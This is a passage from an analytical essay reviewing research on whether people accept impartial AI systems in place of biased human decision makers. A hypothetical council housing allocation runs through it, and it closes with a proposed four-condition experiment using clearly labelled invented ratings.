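In a much larger study, participants did judge leaders who favoured the participants' own group, and they trusted impartial leaders more. In late 2020, Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) surveyed 23,929 people in 22 countries for *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*. Some participants read about a leader who wanted to send COVID-19 medicine or protective equipment made in their country to wherever in the world it would do the most good. Others read about a leader who wanted to keep it for the country's own citizens. Average trust was 4.51 out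 of 7 for the impartial leader and 3.98 for the other.

Participants also voted on which leader should control a real donation to UNICEF, knowing that the leader could keep some of the money. About 60% chose the impartial leader. In the main model, which adjusted for demographics and participants' own views on the policy, the estimated share was 50%, which means impartiality brought no advantage or disadvantage. Some of the other models showed an advantage. The task may also have suited the impartial leader, since someone who wants to send medicine abroad seems a natural choice to handle a donation to a global children's charity.

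People can trust a leader without wanting that leader in charge of their share. This may explain why people trusted a leader who would send their country's medicine abroad, while Duck and Fielding's participants were most satisfied with a leader from their own subgroup who favoured it. A household in group A could believe that an impartial officer is honest and trust him with its money, but still prefer an officer who gives it a better chance of a flat.

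Conflict between the groups may matter too. In Platow's experiments, the preference for fair allocators reversed after a real confrontation, whereas the pandemic scenarios had no particular rival country competing for the medicine. Everett, Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people might judge a leader differently for sharing with a rival than for sharing with an ally.

The impartial leader in their study was also trying to do more good, because sending medicine where people need it most could save more lives. An office couldn't defend the housing system that way. All 100 households are equally needy, so a six-four split would house the same number of needy people as an eight-two split. The office would have to appeal to fairness alone.

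### Friend, representative or official

Whether people approve of favouritism depends largely on what they think the decision maker's role is. The most direct evidence comes from the last study by McManus and colleagues, which had 388 participants. In it, two students email Debbie, a professor, and each wants to use their only day off to talk to her about graduate school. One is a stranger, and the other is her cousin's daughter. Participants judged Debbie to be morally better and more trustworthy if she met the stranger, and thought that this did more to fulfil her obligations. People judged John the opposite way, although he also had a family tie to one of the people who needed help.

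Moore, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Benevolent friends and high integrity leaders*, suggest why roles matter so much. They distinguish benevolence, a motivation to help other people, from integrity, which they define as a motivation to follow universal principles impartially. Benevolence is usually selective, because people tend to help those whose needs they notice or care about. This is not a problem in a close friendship, where you can expect to be the one helped, but in a large group the help may go to someone else. People should therefore want more integrity and less benevolence from someone who deals with many others, is not close to them, or has power over them.

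To test this, the researchers asked 500 working adults in the United States and Britain about eight kinds of relationship at work. Participants rated what they would want from the other person on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer integrity) to +3 (strongly prefer benevolence). They leaned toward benevolence (+0.48) for an equal they were close to and worked with one-to-one, and toward integrity (−1.18) for a distant superior who led a group of five. Emotional closeness made the most difference, followed by group size and then power.

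On this account, people generally want leaders to be impartial because they fear losing out to others. That fear is weaker among those who expect to be favoured, which could explain why members of a group sometimes support a biased leader. They treat the leader as the group's representative, whose job is to get things for them.

The housing officer's position is difficult because the two groups may give him different roles. Group B sees him as a public official who should treat every household alike. Some in group A see him as their representative, and expect him to look after them as a union negotiator looks after union members. They may be wrong to give him that role, but they will judge him by it. To them, an impartial allocation looks like a failure to do his job, even though it meets group B's standard.

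However, the decision maker's role only partly explains these judgements. Duck and Fielding's participants judged leaders of the whole group, but held those from their own side to a laxer standard. People may also choose whichever role makes the outcome they want look right.

### Which role an AI allocator is likely to have

An AI system that allocates housing resembles the distant leader in Moore's study. It deals with many people, is close to none of them, and has power over something they need. Participants most wanted integrity from someone in that position. The system also has no friends or relatives to let down, so it doesn't lose standing the way impartial people do in close relationships. Most households will probably treat it as a neutral official, the role in which impartiality is most welcome.

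But the system's role can depend on how it is introduced and whom it works for. If it replaces an officer whom group A saw as its representative, some A households will feel they have lost an advocate, even though nobody promised them a new one. A system that a residents' association uses to negotiate for its members is an advocate, and the members would reasonably object if it gave equal weight to everyone else. Similarly, a family using an AI personal assistant to apply for a flat would probably object if it recommended a needier applicant.

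A human leader can also earn loyalty by being typical of the group, but people in group A are unlikely to see software as a typical member. Platow and van Knippenberg found that people who identified strongly with their group would support a leader who was typical of it, even if that leader favoured outsiders. An officer from A might therefore keep these people's support after switching to an impartial split, while a system that allocates the flats in the same way loses it. The comparison is loose, because the less typical leaders in that study still belonged to the in-group and resembled the out-group, whereas a housing system need not resemble either group.

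If group A comes to associate the system with group B, for example because a councillor from B pushed for it or a firm from B's end of town built it, the system would be in the position of Duck and Fielding's out-group leader, whom people judge harshly for favouring the other side. Households in group A that think of the officer's eight flats as normal could see the two that moved as favouritism toward B.

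## Who prefers an impartial AI to a biased human

A household can see an AI allocator as neutral and still not want it to decide. People value neutrality most when they expect a human to treat them badly, and group A expects the housing officer to treat it well. Several researchers have studied this by letting people choose between an AI system and a human whose bias they knew about or might suspect.

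### When people know whom the human favours

Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022) asked roughly 120 people recruited online to imagine applying to two companies. At one, an experienced HR manager would use personal judgement to decide whether to hire them, and at the other, an AI program would decide using large amounts of data. Participants thought the AI was more impartial, with an average rating of 4.18 on a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is). But 76.7% of them chose the human. They also thought the human was more likely to give them the job, and one complained, "The machine doesn't take into account my charm". Of those who chose the AI, 93% did so because they thought it was less biased.

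Nobody in that experiment knew what the HR manager's biases were. In another, 369 participants considered four decisions: hiring, lay-offs, university admission and a loan. In the university case, an admissions officer wanted the best students who also fitted certain categories of race, gender, age or social class. The alternative was a program that would admit the best students regardless of category, with no human input. Depending on the version, participants learned that they fitted the officer's preferred categories, that they didn't, or that they couldn't know whether they did.

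| What participants knew about the human's bias | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| It favours them | 63% | 37% |
| It could go either way | 37% | 63% |
| It counts against them | 19% | 81% |

The AI is the same in all three rows, so a general dislike of machines can't explain why support for it varies by 44 points. Most of the variation looks like self-interest. But 37% of the people the officer favoured gave up that advantage, which someone who cared only about getting a place wouldn't do. They may have cared about fairness or just liked the program. The experiment didn't offer an impartial human, so it can't distinguish these motives.

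Participants who didn't know whether the bias would help or hurt them chose the AI 63% of the time, close to the 59% midpoint between the other two groups. They behaved roughly as if help and harm were equally likely.

The scenario in the last experiment, which had 318 participants, hinted at a bias without stating it. Participants imagined being a retail manager applying for a job at a department store. In one version they came from a large, prestigious shop and people in the industry respected them, while in the other they came from a small, insignificant shop and people looked down on them. They chose whether the store's manager or an AI would interview them and make the decision. Only 19.3% of the respected managers chose the AI, compared with 41.4% of those who were looked down on.

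So most people who expected others to look down on them still wanted the human. One reason may be that they weren't told the AI would ignore status. Participants in the low-status version also felt less qualified than those in the other version (3.20 against 2.20 on a five-point scale), and an accurate AI would detect a lack of qualifications too. The low-status group rated impartiality as modestly more important to their choice than the respected managers did (4.03 against 3.74 out of 5).

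### How a town might vote

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much support an impartial system would have in a whole population. Let *p* be the share of people who expect the human to favour them, and suppose everyone else expects the human to be biased against them. Using the figures from the experiment that stated the bias:

Support for the AI = 0.37*p* + 0.81(1 − *p*) = 0.81 − 0.44*p*

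In the housing example, group A makes up 60 of the 100 households, so *p* is 0.6 if everyone knows whom the officer favours. Support for the system is then about 55%. The table compares this with a vote in which every household chooses the better odds, and with the figures from the retail experiment.

| How households choose | A households for the system (of 60) | B households for the system (of 40) | Total support |
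|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better odds | 0 | 40 | 40% |
| As when participants knew the bias | 22 | 32 | 55% |
| As when status implied the bias | 12 | 17 | 28% |

(Household numbers are rounded.)

In the second row the system wins overall, because A households are more willing than B households to vote against their own advantage. But it still loses in group A, by 38 to 22.

Support for the AI falls below half once *p* exceeds about 0.70, so a large enough majority would keep the officer. Because each version of the experiment had only about 120 participants, sampling error alone could put the true threshold anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.85. The retail experiment has no such threshold, because support for the AI is only 41% even when *p* is zero.

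The formula also suggests that exposing a bias could reduce support for the impartial system. Suppose the town knows that the officer plays favourites, but not with whom. If households respond like the participants who were unsure, 63% will support the system. Once they learn that the officer prefers group A, support drops to 55%. On these figures, revealing the direction of a bias reduces support whenever the human favours more than about 41% of the population. The samples are too small to establish an eight-point drop, but a drop would make sense because people who learn that they benefit from a bias have a reason to keep it.

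All of this extrapolates from hypothetical choices by people recruited online, who had no job, loan or university place at stake. They also chose between two decision makers, and preferring one is different from refusing to accept the other. The 38 A households that prefer the officer might still follow the system's decision without complaint, so they should not be counted as a legitimacy cost.

### When bias is only possible

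Chugunova and Luhan (2022), in *Ruled by robots*, ran a similar test with real money and got a very different result. Most of the 362 participants earned tokens in three tasks: a coin toss (standing for luck), counting zeros in a grid (effort) and a puzzle from an intelligence test (talent). A decision maker then saw how many tokens two players had earned and could leave them alone, split them equally or give them all to one player. Each token was worth between 1 and 6 cents, but the players didn't yet know how much.

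In the main versions of the experiment, both players said whether they wanted a human or an algorithm to decide, and chance settled any disagreement. The human was another participant, whom the researchers paid a flat €10 and told only to "make a fair decision". The algorithm based its decisions on a survey of 506 people in Britain and Germany about how to divide the tokens fairly. If one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, it let the first player keep them all about 76% of the time and split them evenly about 22% of the time, in line with the survey answers.

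To make bias possible, Chugunova and Luhan used minimal groups, again based on a choice between Klee and Kandinsky. Only some participants knew which painting the other player and the human decision maker had chosen. Altogether, 192 people made six choices each.

| Possible bias of the human | Number of choices | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the groups | 468 | 63.2% |
| For the participant | 246 | 63.4% |
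| Neither for nor against | 192 | 63.5% |
| Against the participant | 246 | 64.6% |

Participants preferred the algorithm in every case. Those who might lose from the possible bias chose the algorithm only 1.2 points more often than those who might gain. Even if every choice counted as an independent observation, the margin of error would be about nine points, far too small to hide a 44-point difference.

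Participants who had earned more tokens than the other player through effort or talent were more likely to choose a human decision maker, whereas having more tokens from the coin toss made no clear difference. Chugunova and Luhan suggest that these participants may have expected a human to appreciate how they had earned their tokens. If so, they acted from another kind of self-interest, choosing the decision maker they thought would value what they had to offer.

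Participants were slightly less happy with the algorithm than with human decision-makers once it had decided. Participants who experienced both rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher for satisfaction on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for what each decision gave them. The difference in fairness ratings was similar in size but less certain, and it was not significant across all participants.

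The algorithm's ratings also suffered because it decided about each type of token separately. It might redistribute what a player had earned by effort but leave the winnings from the coin toss alone. About 12% of its decisions mixed principles in this way, compared with 5% of the human ones. Participants tolerated fairness principles they didn't share, but they rated decisions that followed no consistent principle 0.76 points lower for satisfaction and 1.38 points lower for fairness. Each part of such a decision reflected what some survey respondents thought was fair, but the combination could look arbitrary.

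Knowing the groups also lowered participants' satisfaction by about 0.3 points, and their fairness ratings seemed to fall by a similar amount. The fall in fairness ratings did not depend on whether the bias might help or hurt the participants, and the possibility of favouritism did not change whom they wanted to decide.

### Known bias and suspected bias

The two sets of experiments differ most obviously in how much participants knew. Claudy and colleagues told participants that the human was biased and in which direction. Chugunova and Luhan's participants had to guess at any bias from a choice of painting. The groups meant nothing outside the experiment, and the human had instructions to be fair and nothing to gain from favouritism. The researchers found no evidence that the human decision makers favoured their own group, so participants who ignored the paintings were right to.

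The human alternative was also less qualified, since an anonymous fellow participant has no special skill in dividing tokens, whereas an HR manager has experience of hiring. The algorithm at least drew on several hundred opinions. This may help explain why 63% chose the algorithm when they had no information about groups, compared with only 23% in the experiment with the two companies. Real stakes may also have mattered, but the experiments differ in too many ways to isolate their effect.

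Other research suggests that people can prefer AI without being told that the human is biased, if the human's group matters to them. In the summer of 2024, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel surveyed about 2,500 Americans for *Ad Machina* about letting AI set the US Federal Reserve's interest rate. Donald Trump, a Republican, first appointed Fed chair Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully associate him with either party. Support for using AI was higher when respondents learned that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. Among people whose view of his affiliation changed as a result, the researchers estimate that seeing him as aligned with the other party raised support by over 45%.

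Party loyalty was enough to produce the effect, even though nobody told these respondents that Powell was biased and an interest rate can't easily single out one party's voters for a benefit. Participants in the retail experiment likewise responded to a prejudice about their status that was only implied. Weak groups may therefore explain more of Chugunova and Luhan's result than the lack of a stated bias does. Repeating their experiment but showing players a record of the human's earlier decisions could test this. If players still ignored the groups after seeing a decision maker repeatedly favour fans of Klee, the lack of a stated bias would not explain the result.

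In the housing office, households' preferences depend largely on what they have seen the officer do. If the officer has given A eight flats out of ten year after year, everyone expects the bias, and households will probably split as they did in the experiment where participants were told of it. A new officer who happens to live at A's end of town is more like a stranger who likes Klee, unless the two groups already distrust each other.

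### Algorithms that ignore groups

The people in these experiments chose who would decide about them. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) instead asked 1,193 Americans to judge algorithms that helped make decisions about other people. About half read about an algorithm that helped companies decide whom to interview, and the rest read about one that helped courts decide whom to release on bail.

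Participants read one of four descriptions of an algorithm. In one, it treated similar people alike whatever their group; in another, it gave priority to groups that had historically faced discrimination; and in a third, it gave priority to groups that decision makers had historically favoured. The fourth left out how the algorithm treated different groups. Participants then rated how fair and objective the algorithm was, and how much they trusted and supported it.

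The group-blind algorithm scored higher on every measure than either algorithm that gave a group priority. Liberals and conservatives rated it about equally well, as did White and non-White participants. Participants broadly condemned the algorithm that favoured historically privileged groups, although liberals condemned it more strongly than conservatives did.

Participants disagreed about favouring marginalised groups. For hiring, liberals liked this about as much as ignoring group membership, while conservatives thought it was as unfair as favouring privileged groups. For bail, the clearest split was by race, with non-White participants rating favouring marginalised groups higher than White participants did on all four measures. Explaining the history of discrimination to some participants beforehand made no detectable difference.

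Lima and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about who is marginalised. The descriptions named no groups, so participants had to supply their own. Most (81.6%) mentioned racial minorities, but White participants in the bail experiment were less likely to do so. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to name several of the groups that came up.

In the flats example, if group A has always done better in the town, an outsider will see the officer's allocation as favouring the privileged, which almost everyone condemns. But some A households may believe their own group is the disadvantaged one, perhaps because an earlier council neglected their end of town. They would see the two extra flats as compensation that a group-blind system takes away. They could agree that favouring privileged groups is wrong and still object to the system.

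Broad approval of group-blind algorithms is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't prove that everyone affected by an impartial system will accept it. The algorithm wasn't deciding on applications from Lima's participants, and they gave up nothing by endorsing equal treatment. When Claudy and colleagues offered people a human who would favour them for their demographic characteristics, 63% chose the human. Some of them might well have called the same favouritism unfair if it had benefited someone else.

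### Judging by the result

The result people get from an algorithm can also change how fair they think it is. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) tested this on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for money. They described an algorithm that would decide which workers got a qualification for exclusive and often better-paid tasks. Each participant saw a randomly assigned pass or fail. The researchers also varied whether the algorithm's error rates were similar or very different across demographic groups.

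Participants thought the algorithm was fairer if it passed them and fairer if it was unbiased, but passing had the larger effect. If the two effects add up, a worker who passes under a biased algorithm will tend to rate it as fairer than a worker who fails under an unbiased one. The effect of passing was weaker among people with more education.

Chugunova and Luhan found a similar effect when the decision stayed the same. Participants rated how the decision maker had divided the tokens, then learned what the tokens were worth and rated one of the divisions again. Their fairness ratings rose more when the division turned out to give them more money.

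These effects can't simply be applied to the whole housing list, because ninety households go without a flat either way. Any large change in opinion from switching to the system will have to come from those ninety, who can judge only by their chances, their group's share or the procedure.

Some evidence suggests that winners care more than losers about who made the decision. *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings* (Utz, 2024) describes ten studies by Yalcin and colleagues (2021) in which people evaluated a company that had made a decision about them. They thought somewhat better of the company when a favorable decision came from a human rather than an algorithm, but the source made no difference when the decision was unfavorable. If that holds for housing, the officer's advantage over the AI would be mainly among the ten households that get a flat.

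Utz's experiments show that people can struggle to tell whom an algorithm favours. In the first, 594 people imagined applying for a loan and saw the percentage of men and women who had wrongly received loans they couldn't repay. In the biased version, the figure was 10.8% for men and 6.2% for women, so the algorithm was too generous to men. Only 47.2% of participants recognised this, and 28.9% thought the algorithm favoured women.

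The unbiased version, with error rates of 8.3% for men and 8.4% for women, did even worse. Only 30.3% of participants said it treated all groups equally, while 53.3% thought it favoured one sex. An office that publishes its system's error rates as evidence of impartiality may persuade few people.

Utz had predicted that women would object more than men to the algorithm that favoured men, and that both would agree about the unbiased one. Instead, the gap between men and women appeared in the unbiased version, in both experiments. This only weakly supports the idea that people judge algorithms by what their own group gains, but it is not a strong test because so many participants misread who gained. Because people can misread this, *p* in the formula above should be the share of people who think the human favours them, which can differ a great deal from the share who actually benefit.

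### Choosing between a human and an AI when applying for a job

The largest test with real consequences comes from hiring. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company that received about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of the roughly 13,000 applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI.

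Here the AI only conducted the interviews. Applicants knew that human recruiters would review them and decide whom to hire, so choosing the AI did not mean giving up human judgement. This makes the result less at odds than it looks with the experiment in which 76.7% wanted an HR manager. The AI was also convenient, since applicants could do the interview at any time, even right after being invited. It was more popular among people applying remotely (82%) than among those who came in person (69%). Even among applicants who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% chose it.

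In the experiment's survey, 3.30% of applicants interviewed by the AI said they felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a human. The difference is statistically significant but comes from only 84 reports. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally fair overall. They were also about equally likely to accept a job offer (92.1% after an AI interview and 93.6% after a human one, a difference that could be due to chance). However, 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI.

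Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a human, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in the language test against 3.37. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built on the same experiment. In the model, applicants choose the interviewer they think will make them look stronger, so the employer can learn something about them from their choice. If the employer uses that information and applicants don't realise it, weaker applicants end up worse off than they would with no choice.

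If a housing office let households choose between the officer and the system, each household's choice would be a clue to its group, as a postcode can be. At the rates in the experiment that stated the bias, 38 of the 45 households choosing the officer would belong to group A. To stay impartial, the office would have to ignore that choice when allocating housing.

It is less clear whether people who fear discrimination prefer AI. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reviews several studies in which they do. Koch-Bayram and colleagues (2023) found that women who had experienced discrimination at work preferred AI more strongly. Pethig and Kroenung (2023) found that women were more likely to prefer an algorithm when the human alternative was a man. In a field study by Avery and colleagues (2024), the share of women among the top applicants for technology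 jobs more than doubled when applicants were told that AI would assess them.

Irlenbusch and colleagues' own experiment suggests the opposite. Participants wrote a job application and could earn more money if they applied and the evaluator ranked them highly. Each person decided whether to apply if the evaluator was a human, if it was ChatGPT, and if it was each of two combinations of them. Application rates were 4.6 percentage points lower among women and 3.2 points lower among men when ChatGPT alone evaluated them than when a human did.

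The researchers also varied whether evaluators could see an applicant's gender. If women had been worried about discrimination by humans, hiding their gender should have changed how they responded to the different evaluators, but it had no effect. As with the paintings, the mere possibility of bias didn't change people's choices. Women are a real group with a long history of facing discrimination, so weak groups can't fully explain Chugunova and Luhan's result. An evaluator who can see that an applicant is a woman is able to discriminate, but isn't necessarily prejudiced. By contrast, Dargnies and colleagues (2026), also in the review, found that workers chose an algorithm more often when they knew that it did not use gender. Telling people clearly what the decision maker will do may matter more than hiding the information that would make bias possible.

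The women least inclined to compete, as measured in an earlier task, applied least often, even though ChatGPT gave their applications the highest scores of any group. They underestimated how well they would do. Households in B could make the same mistake about the housing system. If many don't realise that it would double their chances, fewer than the 32 in the table will support it, and it could lose its narrow majority in the town.

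## Telling dislike of impartiality from dislike of machines

In the housing example, 12 fewer households in group A would accept the system's allocation than the officer's. Some of them may object to the machine rather than the impartial split. Others may object to something that often comes with machines, such as a form with no room to explain their circumstances. The office needs to know why they object, because appointing an impartial officer would win back people who dislike machines but not people who dislike the split.

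### Reduced to a number

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn’t fair*, proposed that people find algorithms unfair because algorithms seem reductionist. In their account, people believe that an algorithm turns a person's qualities into numbers (quantification) and then judges those numbers without their context (decontextualization). These beliefs make a decision seem to rest on incomplete information, even if a human would have decided the same way.

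They tested this in five studies. Four compared a human decision maker directly with an algorithm, and participants rated fairness on a seven-point scale. The other study examined procedures that mix humans and algorithms.

| Participants | Decision | Human | Algorithm | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 people recruited online | Promoting or laying off half a workforce | 4.92 | 4.21 | 0.50 |
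| 1,654 university employees | Promotions, layoffs and pay | 3.52 | 3.35 | 0.11 |
| 197 students | Performance reviews | 4.35 | 3.87 | 0.39 |
| 213 students | Scoring a video interview | – | – | No overall difference |

With an effect of 0.50, someone who read about the human would give the higher rating about 64% of the time, compared with 53% for an effect of 0.11 and 50% for no effect.

In the first of these studies, the gap was about the same for promotions as for layoffs. Participants thought that managers and the algorithm gave similar weight to numbers such as hours worked, but that managers gave more weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude (5.43 against 4.53). They also thought the algorithm used more factors overall (about 7.5 against 6), so they objected to the kind of information it used rather than the amount.

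The university study tested the effect of using an algorithm separately from the effect of relying on numbers. Employees read about a new process that was run by either a human resources team or an algorithm and that considered either measurable factors or personal qualities. Using an algorithm lowered fairness ratings by 0.17 points, emphasizing numbers lowered them by 0.28, and the two effects were additive. Some apparent dislike of machines is therefore dislike of being scored, whether by a machine or a person. A housing officer who worked strictly from a points table would face part of the same complaint.

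This belief is hard to change. In the study of performance reviews, participants expected an algorithm to reduce them to a number more than a manager would (4.80 against 4.03), even after reading that the reviewer would watch a video in which employees put their year in context. In the interview study, students prepared for a recording that they believed could lead to real job opportunities, although the researchers never made the recordings. When students knew little about how the scoring worked, they rated the human and the algorithm as about equally fair. A detailed description of what the evaluator would look for raised the human's perceived fairness (d = 0.46) but not the algorithm's.

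Despite the paper's title, none of the studies told participants that the managers were biased or that the algorithm was not, so participants could picture any kind of manager. Newman and colleagues leave this to future work, suggesting that people might react differently to an algorithm explicitly described as ignoring race. Their results show that people dislike being reduced to data, and how much, but not how people react to losing an advantage.

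### Good news from an algorithm

Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, in *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*, found that people mostly still object to a machine when it gives them what they want. In the first experiment, 249 people imagined applying for a job that matched their profile. They rated the process 7.95 out of 10 for fairness if the hiring manager screened the applications, and 3.79 if an algorithm did so alone. That gap is about 1.8 standard deviations, more than three times the largest in the table above.

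In the second experiment, 272 people learned whether the company had shortlisted them, and then who had made the decision. Shortlisted participants rated the fairness of the process 7.30 if a human had chosen them and 5.11 if an algorithm had. The researchers had predicted that being shortlisted would remove the gap, but at most it narrowed the gap (p = 0.095). Participants found being shortlisted by an algorithm about as fair as being rejected by a human. Lavanchy and colleagues attribute this to a belief that algorithms can't recognise what makes a candidate unique, which is close to what Newman and colleagues call decontextualization.

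Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, found almost the opposite in six experiments with 2,794 people. In one, 177 students imagined a dispute with another intern over credit for a project and a job offer. Either a human resources manager or an AI system settled it. Participants who lost rated the AI 0.72 points fairer than the manager on a seven-point scale, while the winners rated the two about equally. In another experiment, 421 American adults imagined a dispute over a bonus, and the losers rated the AI 0.53 points fairer. Reminding people that AI can be biased reduced the AI's advantage.

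The studies may disagree for a few reasons. Lavanchy and colleagues described an algorithm that scanned applications with no human involvement, and gave no details of how it worked. Choi and Chao described a system that had ten years of personnel data and would consider each person's past behaviour, which answers part of the complaint about context. The dispute in Choi and Chao's scenario also had two sides, so a manager could have favoured one of them, whereas nothing in the job application scenario suggested that the recruiter had a favourite.

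The two papers also measured fairness differently. Lavanchy and colleagues asked how fair the process was. Choi and Chao averaged ratings of how fair, impartial and free of bias the decision maker was, and people already see the last two as strengths of machines. A household in group A could rate the housing system as highly impartial because it takes two flats away from A, and resent it for the same reason. A study of legitimacy costs should therefore measure fairness and impartiality separately.

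An experiment on police decisions, *Artificial fairness?*, found no overall difference in perceived fairness between an algorithm and a human, though people thought decisions were less biased when they turned out well. Dislike of machines can be very large, absent or reversed, depending on the task and the question, so an office can't subtract a fixed amount for it from its refusal figures.

### Moral decisions and rule enforcement

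Choosing which of two needy households gets a home is partly a moral decision, and people may object more to machines when morality is involved. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) describes earlier work by Bigman and Gray (2018), which found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in transport, parole and healthcare, seemingly because machines lack inner experience. A household might feel that a machine that can't feel cold or fear shouldn't decide who gets a home.

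But people react differently when a machine enforces a moral rule that someone else has made. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) described companies that used either an executive or an AI system to check their own operations for ethical problems. In the descriptions, both had the same training and tasks, and executives earned more when profits were higher. People were somewhat more willing to buy running shoes (d = 0.26), milk (d = 0.42) and T-shirts (d = 0.32) when the AI did the checking. In a version about a bank, participants rated the company 5.24 out of 7 with the AI and 4.21 with the human. They suspected the human of ulterior motives much more than the AI (4.36 against 3.02), and this explained part of the difference.

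These participants were customers who neither gained nor lost from the company's decision. The executive also had an obvious temptation, as a housing officer from group A does. The study suggests that households could react to the same allocation in two different ways. If the council has already decided that need comes first and that lots settle ties, the system only enforces that rule. But if households think the system itself decided that long residence doesn't count, they may see a machine making moral choices for them.

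Whether people accept an AI decision also depends on what they think the decision requires. In a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, reported by MIT Sloan, people preferred AI for tasks such as predicting sales or dating a painting, where they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when both conditions hold. Drawing lots among equally needy households requires no personal treatment, but judging whether they are equally needy does. Households that doubt their needs are equal will want a person to look at their case.

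### Old attitudes to old systems

The older gaps are a poor guide to how large the effect is now, because the belief that AI can't handle context may have weakened since they were measured. Newman and colleagues submitted their paper in 2018, and participants in their first study read that an algorithm was "a computerized decision-making tool". Lavanchy and colleagues suspect that applicants still picture software that scans CVs for keywords and rejects a statistician who wrote "numeric modeler". Many people today would instead picture a chatbot that can read a letter about their circumstances and ask a sensible question about it.

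Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from about 76,000 people over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). They conclude that the aversion depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly, and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. The newest experiments also found different attitudes in different contexts. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people preferred AI as an enforcer of rules, while Myers and Everett found that people still trusted AI less than humans as a source of moral advice.

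### Utilitarian advisers

Myers and Everett ran four studies in Britain, with 2,604 people, on how people judge human and artificial advisers who give utilitarian advice. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. It departs from ordinary morality in at least two ways. It allows harming one person to help several others (instrumental harm), and it requires helping people impartially, even when one's own family loses out (impartial beneficence).

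The first study used dilemmas about instrumental harm, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find a group of people in hiding. The second study, with 1,030 participants, added two dilemmas about impartial beneficence. In one, an engineer can spend a week rebuilding houses or looking after her lonely, housebound mother. In the other, a man can give his savings to a malaria charity or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Each participant saw two advisers, either both human or both AI, and only one gave utilitarian advice.

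Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the humans, and the utilitarian advisers less than the others. The two effects were roughly additive, and utilitarian advice did not reduce trust significantly more when it came from an AI (p = 0.129).

In the dilemmas about Janet and Simon, 67% of participants preferred helping the person who was closer and 22% preferred the impartial option. Participants trusted the impartial adviser less, but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for whether participants agreed with the advice. They still trusted the AI less than the human after the same adjustment. In these dilemmas, participants seem to have distrusted impartial advice because they disagreed with it, and to have distrusted the AI for some other reason.

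People also expected AI to be utilitarian. They were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did. In the last study, 377 people read about four advisers with different patterns of judgement and guessed which was most likely to be an AI. Almost half (48.5%) picked the one who always endorsed killing one person to save more, about twice the rate expected from random guessing.

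Even participants who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with the AI more in the future than with a human who had given the same advice. They seemed to treat good advice from a machine as a fluke. Similarly, a household could accept this year's allocation and still not want the system to make next year's.

### Why a neutral allocation isn't utilitarian

An allocation can be neutral between groups without maximising anything, so these results about utilitarian advice don't show that people distrust impartial AI.

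The two differ in the case of the flats. All the households are equally needy, so a utilitarian who looked only at the total benefit would not object to the officer's favouritism. Now suppose the flats are at A's end of town, so each A household would save a little on moving costs. A strict utilitarian would give all ten flats to A, because that raises the total, even though it leaves B with nothing. A lottery among all 100 households would still give A about six.

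The advice also concerned people's personal lives. Janet was deciding how to spend her own week, and the impartial choice meant leaving her mother alone. A housing office doesn't neglect a relative by treating two groups alike. The earlier research on friends and political leaders showed that people who want partiality from a friend may want impartiality from someone in public office. Myers and Everett raise the possibility that an AI adviser's role is closer to the political leader's, but on average their participants still trusted the impartial advisers less.

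The stereotype of machines as utilitarian does carry over. If people assume that machines always pursue the greatest total benefit, a household could reject a neutral housing system because it suspects the system would sacrifice it for others, even though the system's rule doesn't allow that.

### A test with four cells

To separate dislike of impartiality from dislike of machines, a researcher could describe four decision makers to members of group A: a partial officer who gives A eight flats, an impartial officer who gives A six, and an AI system that does each of these. Each participant would read one description and rate its fairness from 1 to 7. The researcher would then calculate:

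Contrast = (AI impartial − AI partial) − (human impartial − human partial)

The first bracket is the effect of impartiality on an AI's rating, and the second is its effect on a human's rating. A negative contrast means that impartiality lowers an AI's rating more than a human's, or raises it less. The ratings below are invented to show how different attitudes would look.

| Attitude in group A (invented) | Human partial | Human impartial | AI partial | AI impartial | Biased officer to impartial AI | Contrast |
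|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes machines | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Dislikes losing the advantage | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Dislikes both | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Resents impartiality more from an AI | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Expects an AI to be impartial | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | −1.0 | +1.5 |

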